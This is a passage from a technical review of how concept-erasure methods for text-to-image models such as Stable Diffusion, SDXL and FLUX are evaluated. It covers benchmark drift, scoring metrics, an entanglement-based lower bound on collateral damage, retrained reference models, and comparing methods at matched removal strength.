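| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | 33.7% | 2.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 45.3% | 4.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 67.8% | 14.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 67.0% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 84.4% | 31.0% |

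GenEval's scores for older models are within about 3 points of human judgment, so it is still usable for the versions of Stable Diffusion that erasure researchers usually edit. Its scores are about 10 points too low for FLUX.1-dev and almost 18 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Kamath and colleagues call this *benchmark drift*. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photographs, and images from newer generators resemble those photographs less and less.

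*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for improving composition, reports the same problem. GenEval's scorer rejected 227 of the method's pictures, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them met the prompt. GPT-5.5 checked only the rejected pictures, so it couldn't find any that the scorer had wrongly accepted.

Drift could distort a comparison between an original and an erased model, because the scorer's error depends on what the pictures look like. Suppose an edit reduces FLUX's true score from 73% to 65% and also makes its pictures plainer, more like COCO's. If the scorer underrates the original model by 10 points but the edited one by only 2, both get 63%, and the comparison shows no loss. Having people check a few hundred pictures from each model would reveal this difference in the scorer's error.

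### Newer ways to score a prompt

VQAScore, an earlier alternative to detectors, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues combine this approach with TIFA's separate questions in *Soft-TIFA*, which uses one question per element of the prompt and keeps the probabilities.

The banana-and-dog prompt has four elements. Suppose a picture shows a yellow banana and a brown dog, and the scorer gives 0.05 for "green", 0.95 for "banana", 0.90 for "brown" and 0.95 for "dog". The ordinary average is

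$$\frac{0.05 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.95}{4} \approx 0.71,$$

which estimates the share of elements the model got right. The geometric mean punishes a single failure more heavily:

$$(0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.95)^{1/4} \approx 0.45.$$

The metric estimates whether a picture satisfies the whole prompt. Given one correct and one incorrect picture, its geometric version ranks the correct one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA.

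Soft-TIFA also seems to stay reliable for longer as new generators come out. With each of three VQA models, VQAScore agreed less with human ratings on pictures from generators released after that VQA model. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, perhaps because "is the banana green?" is an easier question than whether a picture matches a long prompt. Kamath and colleagues recommend open-source scorers because a company can change or withdraw a proprietary one. The advice also suits erasure research, where someone may want to add a new method to a comparison a year later.

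Harder prompts bring the floor effect back. Stable Diffusion 2.1 gets about 20 of GenEval 2's 800 prompts (2.5%) completely right, and version 1.4 would probably do worse. For these models, an evaluator should rely on the share of correct elements, which is 33.7% for version 2.1 and leaves room to measure a loss. The whole-prompt score has more room to fall on a generator that gets nearly all the elements right.

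Older benchmarks can also use prompts that are too simple. *CompAlign* (2025) points out that T2I-CompBench++ mostly tests prompts with no more than two objects or characters. Those prompts won't show whether an edit makes a model worse at rendering a third or fourth.

The objects in an image can match the prompt but be badly drawn. *DynEval* (2026) introduces a scorer that rates both prompt match and image quality. It reports that the scorer agrees with people better overall than existing scorers do across 11 benchmarks.

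### Erased SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX models

Li and colleagues surveyed 22 erasure methods and found that 9 had a published test or official code for at least one of three newer generators, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Only one method had either for Stable Diffusion 3.

Tests on these models mostly use the older measures of retained ability. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) compares its method with FLUX.1-dev adaptations of ESD, UCE, MACE and other methods, and reports COCO FID and CLIP scores. *GrOCE* (2025) tests SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell with 80 template prompts about Snoopy, Mickey, SpongeBob and Pikachu.

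On FLUX.1-dev, *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that removing nudity with the EraseAnything method lowered the CLIP score from 0.235 to 0.223. A change to the training raised it to 0.228. The first drop is 1.2 points on the 100-point scale. In tests by George and colleagues, a similar difference in CLIP score accompanied a 12-percentage-point difference in correct pictures, with the lower score going with fewer correct ones, though the two studies may scale CLIP differently.

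Results from GenEval, T2I-CompBench++ or GenEval 2 are hard to find for erased versions of these generators. They would be good models to test because their unedited versions score well above Stable Diffusion 1.4, which leaves more room to measure a loss. On T2I-CompBench++, Stable Diffusion 3 scores 0.81 for color and 0.32 for 2D position, and FLUX.1-schnell scores 0.74 and 0.29, compared with 0.38 and 0.12 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. If erasure cut Stable Diffusion 3's position score by 20%, the drop would be 0.064, more than half of Stable Diffusion 1.4's entire position score.

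## Deciding whether a measured loss is too large

If a model keeps 80% of its accuracy on donkeys after an editor erases the concept "horse", whether the 20% loss counts against the method depends on how much a perfect method would have lost. Nobody has a perfect method to test, so researchers have tried to estimate that loss by calculating the least damage any edit must do and by training models without examples of the target concept. An evaluator can also check whether another method removes the concept as thoroughly with less loss.

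### A lower limit from overlapping concepts

Wang and colleagues argue that some damage is unavoidable because a target overlaps with other concepts inside the model. They treat each prompt as a point, given by the same kind of cross-attention recording they used to choose neighbors. The points from all prompts that draw a concept, each widened into a ball of radius $\rho$, form that concept's *activation region*. The *entanglement coefficient* is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

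$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}(R_{\text{target}} \cap R_{\text{others}})}{\text{vol}(R_{\text{target}})}.$$

Nobody can compute these volumes directly in a space with so many dimensions, so the researchers estimate $\kappa$ from 50 points per concept. They count the share of the target's points that have a neighbor concept's point within the median distance between pairs of the target's own points. The estimate is 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

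After the edit, the generator produces the target with probability at most $\varepsilon$ for any prompt. The preservation error $\gamma$ is an upper bound on the average distance the edit moves the points of prompts about other concepts.

The proof has two main assumptions. The first is smoothness: if two points are a distance $d$ apart, their probabilities of drawing a given concept differ by at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$. The second is that an edit which removes the target moves every point in the target's region by at least some distance $\Delta$. The argument then runs as follows:

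1. Take a prompt that always draws the target. The edit lowers that probability from 1 to at most $\varepsilon$, a change of at least $1-\varepsilon$.
2. By smoothness, a change that large requires the prompt's point to move at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. This gives $\Delta$ a value.
3. Other concepts occupy a share $\kappa$ of the target's region. If their prompts land in that shared part with a probability of at least $\kappa$, the edit moves those points too.
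4. Averaged over prompts about other concepts, the movement is therefore at least $\kappa$ times $(1-\varepsilon)/L$:

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

If $\kappa$ is above zero, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ can't both be zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that perfect erasure is the wrong goal for entangled concepts.

### Gaps in the argument

Step 3 requires a further assumption, which the researchers state in an appendix. The coefficient $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region, but the step requires a share of the other concepts' prompts, and the two can be very different. Suppose the model can generate 100 other concepts, and five of them lie entirely inside dog's region. Even if those five covered 89% of the region, only 5% of prompts about other concepts would fall inside it. The step is more plausible if "other concepts" means only close neighbors, and the experiments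 do measure movement on neighbors.

Another problem is that the smoothness assumption alone doesn't show that erasing horses must affect a prompt that always draws a donkey and never a horse. This prompt and one that always draws a horse differ by 1 in their probability of drawing a horse, so their points must be at least $1/L$ apart. If the radius $\rho$ is smaller than that, the donkey prompt can't lie in the horse region. If $\rho$ is larger, it can, but removing horses doesn't require its point to move, because it never drew a horse. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that points near the target's point move as far as it does. Without that assumption, the argument applies only to prompts whose pictures may contain the target, as pictures of labradors contain dogs.

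The bound's biggest hidden problem is the constant $L$, which converts the distance between activations into a maximum change in the picture. Smoothness doesn't guarantee any minimum change, so the donkey's point could move a long way and the model could still draw a good donkey. Even if the bound holds, it doesn't follow that any donkeys must be lost.

The value of $L$ is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues varied the wording of prompts and found no ratio of probability change to distance above 0.174. Using 0.174 as $L$, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, gives a bound of about 4.4 for horse. From STEREO's results they infer an $L$ of about 0.0034, which would raise the bound to 226. Much of this gap probably comes from a difference in units, because the first calculation averages activations over the image and the second doesn't. After STEREO erased horse, neighbors moved by about 9 on the first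 scale and 233 on the second. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the gap to behavior near the classifier's decision boundary.

Their main evidence that the bound is tight has a similar weakness. They measured how far STEREO moved the neighbors' points for each of the five targets and solved the bound for $L$. The values all fell between 0.0032 and 0.0035, as they should if one constant applies throughout. But they measured the movement at a later layer than the one they used to estimate the overlap. At the later layer, the overlap estimates are 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, and using that layer's estimates gives values of $L$ from about 0.0015 to 0.0050.

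### What thirteen methods lost

The experiments are useful whether or not the proof holds. The table gives averages over the five targets for nine of the thirteen methods. "Kept" means the average retention ratio, and *DamageGap* is the share kept on controls minus the share kept on neighbors. SEOT adjusts the prompt's embedding during generation, and CPE adds small trained gates to the attention layers.

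| Method | Target removed | Neighbors kept | Controls kept | DamageGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% | 10.7 |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1% | 98.7% | 13.6 |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% | 16.4 |
| TRuST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% | 21.6 |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% | 27.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% | 27.9 |
| SLD (maximum) | 99.6% | 58.8% | 89.1% | 30.3 |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% | 37.4 |
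| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% | 52.8 |

No method removed more than 90% of the target and kept more than 80% of its neighbors. SEOT kept far more of them than STEREO but removed less of the target. Prompts that referred to the target only indirectly, such as one about a jockey at a racetrack, still produced it 24.5% of the time with SEOT and 3.5% with STEREO.

Most methods left controls nearly intact, so their damage is concentrated near the target. The exception is STEREO. After it erased horse, the model kept only 27% of its accuracy on controls. Overlap between horses and donkeys can't explain that loss.

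Wang and colleagues' strongest evidence that overlap causes the damage is that STEREO's neighbor score falls steadily as $\kappa$ rises. However, many of the neighbors, including all five for dog, are subtypes of the target, so erasing the target should erase them too. The last column assumes that STEREO erased every subtype and shows the most it can have kept of the other neighbors.

| Target | Estimated $\kappa$ | Neighbors kept by STEREO | Most it can have kept, without subtypes |
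|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0% | 32% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6% | 35% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7% | 34% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8% | 69% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8% | – |

The downward trend disappears. If some subtypes survived, the true figures are lower than those in the last column, and separate scores for each neighbor would show by how much. But the number of subtypes in each list could account for the entire published trend.

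Subtypes also inflate the overlap estimate. For horse, the points for "mare" alone cover 78% of the target's points, and adding "pony" brings the total to its final 81%. This overlap is expected because a mare is a horse. The neighbors that aren't horses cover much less on their own: 41% for donkey, 30% for zebra and 22% for mule.

The dog result needs checking for another reason. STEREO reportedly kept 64% of the original accuracy on controls, yet only 4.8% of all 650 neighbor and control pictures were correct. If the original model drew the controls reliably, the 150 control pictures alone should have contributed about 15 percentage points to that overall figure.

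Wang and colleagues added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car to fill in the range between castle and the animals, and tested four methods. As estimated $\kappa$ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, the average share of neighbors kept fell from 65.0% to 58.8%. Almost every neighbor on these lists is a subtype, such as cobra for snake or sedan for car, so the share of subtypes can't create much of a trend here, and the trend that remains is small. Using subtypes as neighbors also means that failed erasures can be counted as successes. ESD's edit for snake counts as one of the few clean erasures because the model kept 81.3% of its accuracy on anacondas, cobras, pythons and other snakes, even though this shows that it can still generate snakes.

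Castle is better evidence, because none of its neighbors is a subtype. SEOT removed it from 98.0% of pictures and kept 98.2% of neighbor accuracy. So at least one target can be removed with almost no loss of neighbor accuracy, which fits castle's low estimate of $\kappa$. But that estimate is unstable, since castle's overlap is 0.77 when measured at step 10 of 50 instead of step 25.

### The same test on SDXL and FLUX

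Wang and colleagues tested ESD on SDXL with three targets. The model kept 90.9% of neighbor accuracy after erasing cat, 85.0% after castle and 77.1% after dog. The overlap estimates (0.65, 0.72 and 0.92) predict this order. Stronger removal doesn't explain it, because ESD removed cat from 99% of pictures and dog from only 77%. But three results would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and dog's subtypes are a problem here too.

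Nobody can test the predicted trend on FLUX yet, because it has no matching layer and the substitute measure gave an overlap of 0.99 between an airplane and a teapot. The damage hardly varied between targets. ESD kept 35.6% of neighbor accuracy for dog, 37.8% for cat and 40.5% for castle, although none of castle's neighbors is just another word for a castle.

ESD removed dogs from about the same share of pictures on all three generators (75% to 78%), but the neighbor scores were 93.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 77.1% on SDXL and 35.6% on FLUX. Newer generators may be more vulnerable to this kind of damage. But the edits also differed in which weights they trained and for how many steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator.

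An evaluator can still use the overlap estimate as a warning. Computing it requires only the original model, and a high value suggests which targets will need the most careful neighbor tests. Removing subtypes from the list before computing it would make the warning more useful. An evaluator can't use the estimate to justify a particular loss, because nobody can yet convert $\kappa$ into a number of ruined pictures.

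### A model that never saw the target

A retrained reference model avoids the theory, because it lets an evaluator split the loss into two parts:

$$A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{erased}} = (A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{retrained}}) + (A_{\text{retrained}} - A_{\text{erased}}).$$

The first part is what removal would cost even if done perfectly, and the second is the excess.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, built such references with UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that combines artistic styles with objects. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the whole collection to get the model they would edit. They then went back to the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned it without any Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh pictures, three times with different random seeds. They used four methods to erase the three styles from the first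 model, one style at a time.

To compare an erased model with a retrained one, they introduced FADE, which uses images generated by both:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\!\left[\log\frac{p_r(x\mid c)}{p_u(x\mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\!\left[\log\frac{p_u(x\mid c)}{p_r(x\mid c)}\right].$$

Here $p_r$ is the retrained model's probability of generating image $x$ from prompt $c$, and $p_u$ is the erased model's. The first term is large if the retrained model generates images that are unlikely under the erased model, and the second is large if the erased model generates images that are unlikely under the retrained one. The score is zero if the two models are identical.

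Calculating these probabilities exactly takes too much computation for a diffusion model, so Cho and colleagues estimate the ratio from denoising errors. They add noise to a picture at 100 different levels, use both models to predict the noise, and add up the differences between the models' weighted squared errors. If the weighted errors on one of the retrained model's pictures total 10 for the retrained model and 14 for the erased one, that picture contributes 4 to the first term. The estimate relies on the assumption that denoising error misstates the true probability by a similar amount for both models, which is harder to trust after an edit has distorted one of them.

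The results for Picasso are typical. EDiff is the method some other papers call EraseDiff.

| Model | Picasso removed | Other styles correct | FID | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 0% | 98% | 49.0 | 86.0 |
| Retrained | 99% | 93% | 49.8 | 1.0 |
| SalUn | 89% | 92% | 62.4 | 213.3 |
| ESD | 100% | 81% | 67.4 | 176.3 |
| Scissorhands | 97% | 70% | 91.0 | 186.2 |
| EDiff | 100% | 76% | 74.6 | 341.5 |

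The retrained models are the closest thing to a perfect eraser in any of these studies, and they lost very little. FID rose by less than a point, and accuracy on other styles fell by 5 points. Even that drop may overstate the loss from erasure, because the retrained models had also never seen Monet or Van Gogh. If those were among the "other styles" in the test, two unfamiliar styles out of roughly 50 would account for about 4 of the 5 points. ESD lost 17 points, at least 12 more than erasure required.

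FADE more than doubled for every method, so all four erased models ended up farther from the retrained model than the original model was. SalUn nearly matches the retrained model's accuracy on other styles and has the best FID of the four, yet its FADE is 213.3.

The scores disagree because they measure different behavior. Accuracy on other styles comes from prompts that don't name Picasso, and the removal score only measures whether a picture is recognizably his. FADE, as Cho and colleagues mainly use it, compares the erased model with the retrained one on prompts that name the missing style. The retrained models drew a consistent substitute for that style. When asked for Van Gogh, they produced browns and blues with wavy backgrounds across training seeds. ESD and EDiff drew pictures with hardly any style. A classifier labels both kinds of picture "not Van Gogh", but the retrained model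 would almost never draw pictures with so little style.

A large FADE isn't evidence of collateral damage. Scissorhands had the lowest FADE of the four methods on Van Gogh, 149.2, but got only 51% of the other styles right. SalUn's FADE on Van Gogh rose from 108.2 to 216.9, even though it left Van Gogh recognizable in 74% of pictures. To measure damage with FADE, an evaluator would have to compute it on prompts for neighboring concepts and controls.

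The reason for the erasure determines whether a mismatch on the target itself matters. Cho and colleagues point out that if a model goes blank only for Van Gogh, people can tell that someone erased Van Gogh. Revealing the erasure could matter when the target is a private person's face. When it is a painter's style, users may find a plain picture just as acceptable as an odd substitute.

### When retraining is affordable

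Most evaluators can't apply this standard to a full text-to-image model because training one costs too much. A single retrained copy also isn't enough, because two copies trained with different seeds will differ slightly. Cho and colleagues needed to know the size of that difference, between 0.3 and 1.9 on FADE, to decide what counts as a match.

Retraining is practical when the target entered the model during a short fine-tuning run. The evaluator can repeat the run from the same starting model without the target's pictures. This works only if the starting model hadn't already learned the target, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 had learned Van Gogh. An invented character or a style with a made-up name meets this condition. Cho and colleagues' experiments on language models also met it because they used TOFU, a collection of questions about fictitious authors.

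Small generators trained from scratch are another option. In either case, the amount the retrained copy lost on each neighboring concept can be used as a reference for a large model. If leaving out an invented animal lowers the scores of its closest relatives by 1 or 2 points, a 40-point drop for donkeys after a method erases horses from Stable Diffusion needs an explanation, even though nobody has retrained Stable Diffusion without horses.

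### Comparing methods at the same removal

Most evaluators will have neither a usable bound nor a retrained model. They can still compare methods that have removed the target concept to the same degree. Otherwise, methods that erase weakly look best, as Forget-Me-Not did when it earned a high CARE score even though the model could still generate tench.

*Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen methods by erasing ten concepts one after another and using a vision-language model to judge the pictures. The paper's own method, LACU, redirects each prompt to the closest safe alternative and rehearses the nearest neighbors. The table shows five of the thirteen methods. The original model scored 89%.

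| Method | Removed, after 1 erasure | Related concepts correct | Removed, after 5 erasures | Related concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseFlow | 98% | 27% | 92% | 7% |
| AGE | 99% | 49% | 99% | 36% |
| Concept Ablation | 95% | 73% | 89% | 58% |
| DUGE | 96% | 70% | 69% | 73% |
| LACU | 99% | 84% | 89% | 80% |

After the first erasure, all thirteen methods had removed between 95% and 99% of the target, so differences in their accuracy on related concepts are easy to interpret. EraseFlow did far more damage than necessary, since other methods removed as much of the target and kept two or three times the accuracy on those concepts.

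After five erasures, accuracy on related concepts is misleading on its own. DUGE scores twice as high as AGE, but it fails to remove the targets from 31% of pictures, compared with 1% for AGE. DUGE's accuracy on related concepts rose slightly as its removal weakened. LACU and Concept Ablation can still be compared because both have 89% removal, and LACU leads by 22 points. George and colleagues designed LACU and chose the test, so its lead needs an independent check.

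Using the same settings for every target doesn't give equal removal either. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ESD removed cat from 66% of pictures and bear from 94.5%. It kept 87% of cat's neighbors and 58% of bear's. The larger loss for bear may be because bear is harder to erase without harming its neighbors, or because ESD erased it more thoroughly.

Methods should be matched on indirect prompts too. AdvUnlearn and STEREO both removed nearly all horses on direct prompts, but indirect prompts, which only hinted at horses, still worked 23% of the time on AdvUnlearn and 7.5% on STEREO. For bear, the two methods are within a point of each other on both kinds of prompt. For castle, they are equal on direct prompts and within a point on indirect ones, but AdvUnlearn kept 83% of castle's neighbors and STEREO kept 32%. STEREO therefore did at least 51 points more damage than erasing castle requires.

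This kind of comparison gives an upper limit on unavoidable loss without any theory. If one method removes the target and keeps 83%, a method that keeps less has lost more than removing the target requires.

### Drawing the trade-off curve

Two methods rarely remove a concept to the same degree at their default settings, so the evaluator has to vary their strength. Most methods have a setting for this, such as the number of training steps or the guidance strength $\eta$ in ESD, the safety guidance scale in SLD, and the number of suppressed features or the suppression strength in SAeUron.

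1. Choose five or more strengths per method, from one that barely removes the target to one that clearly damages the model. Start every edit from a fresh copy of the original.
2. Run the same prompts and seeds on each edited model, and measure removal (with direct and indirect prompts), neighbors and controls.
3. Plot removal against the share of neighbors kept, and drop any setting that another setting of the same method beats on both.
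4. Decide on a minimum removal before looking at the curves, and compare the methods there.

The next table uses invented figures for two methods.

| Strength | Method A: removed | Method A: neighbors kept | Method B: removed | Method B: neighbors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 95% | 85% | 84% |
| Default | 80% | 90% | 95% | 75% |
| Strong | 95% | 60% | 99% | 68% |

Method A's measured loss is 15 points smaller than method B's at default settings, but 15 points larger at 95% removal. A paper that reports only the default results would lead anyone who needs 95% removal to choose the wrong method.

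Published results seldom include more than one strength per method. Li and colleagues report two settings for SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Moving from the strong setting to the maximum raised average removal from 88.6% to 91.8% and lowered the CLIP score on 200 COCO captions from 24.80 to 24.40. Two settings are too few to show whether the loss is about to rise steeply, and a COCO score will miss most damage to neighboring concepts.

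The evaluator should choose the erasure strength on one set of prompts and report results on another, because choosing it on the test prompts would favor whichever method has the most settings to try. Each plotted value also needs an uncertainty interval, because a gap of a few points between two curves may be due to chance.

### What a single score conceals

A combined score avoids the need for a curve by fixing how much retention can be lost for a given gain in removal. Receler, for instance, ranked first on EraseBench's harmonic mean despite heavily damaging neighboring concepts. But someone removing illegal imagery shouldn't accept the same tradeoff as someone removing a painter's style.

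DamageGap subtracts neighbor retention from control retention, so a method can improve its score by damaging the controls. After erasing tree, STEREO kept 26.6% of neighbor accuracy and 32.0% of control accuracy, for a gap of 5.4 points. ESD kept 82.4% and 98.9%, for a gap of 16.5. A smaller gap is supposed to be better, so STEREO outscores ESD because it damaged the controls almost as much as the neighbors. The gap also doesn't show that ESD removed only 39.7% of the target, while STEREO removed 100%.

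Choosing the model with the highest retention among those that meet a minimum removal rate is safer than using any of these formulas. The evaluator should still report each score separately, so that readers who prefer a different minimum can make their own choice.

### Opposite verdicts on SAeUron

SAeUron, which suppresses some of a model's internal features, shows how much a verdict can depend on settings. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it kept 85.6% of neighbor accuracy after erasing cat, 82.5% after horse and 63.5% after bear. Removal was moderate, averaging 78.4% across the four animals they tested. From those three results, an evaluator would call the method gentle but say it leaves some of the target behind.

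Li and colleagues found that SAeUron was the only method that removed all six of their targets from 100% of pictures, but its CLIP score on ordinary COCO captions fell from 25.75 to an average of 14.07. Every other method they tried on Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged above 24. A score of 14 means the pictures had almost nothing to do with their captions, so SAeUron's perfect removal score is not evidence that it erased the targets precisely.

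The two studies erased different concepts. Wang and colleagues erased animals for which SAeUron's developers had released features, and suppressed one feature per target. They left out castle because it had no released feature of its own and a broader "architectures" feature failed to suppress castles. Li and colleagues erased nudity, Van Gogh, church, garbage truck, parachute and tench. They used official weights where these existed, and otherwise the developers' code and settings.

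The scores suggest one general failure rather than six separate ones. The CLIP score was between 14.2 and 14.5 for five of the six targets, and 12.8 for Van Gogh. If the damage came from overlap with each target, it should differ more between targets as unlike as nudity and a garbage truck. Features that didn't fit the targets, or a suppression strength that was too high, would better explain the similar scores, but it isn't clear from the two papers which one was the cause.

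In Wang and colleagues' results, SAeUron kept only 4.3% of neighbor accuracy after erasing dog, even though direct prompts still produced a dog 22% of the time. The model also lost 27% of its accuracy on controls, so the damage went beyond the dog breeds, whose loss alone could pass for successful removal. SAeUron had looked safe when erasing cat with the same number of features, but it looked harmful when erasing dog.

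Other methods also do much more damage when they erase some concepts than others. Li and colleagues adapted ESD to Stable Diffusion 3, where the CLIP score stayed at 25.37 after it erased nudity but fell to 14.54 after it erased Van Gogh. Their own method, CeFlune, scored 19.58 after erasing parachute from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and at least 24.5 in every other test on the two models.

An evaluator who sees a collapse should first try to reproduce a result from the method's own paper, then lower the erasure strength and run the test again. If performance on ordinary captions recovers while the target remains erased, the first setting was too strong. If it recovers only when the target returns, the method has a poor trade-off. Running SAeUron at several strengths on both sets of targets would show whether the two studies measured different points on one trade-off curve or one of them ran the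 method incorrectly.
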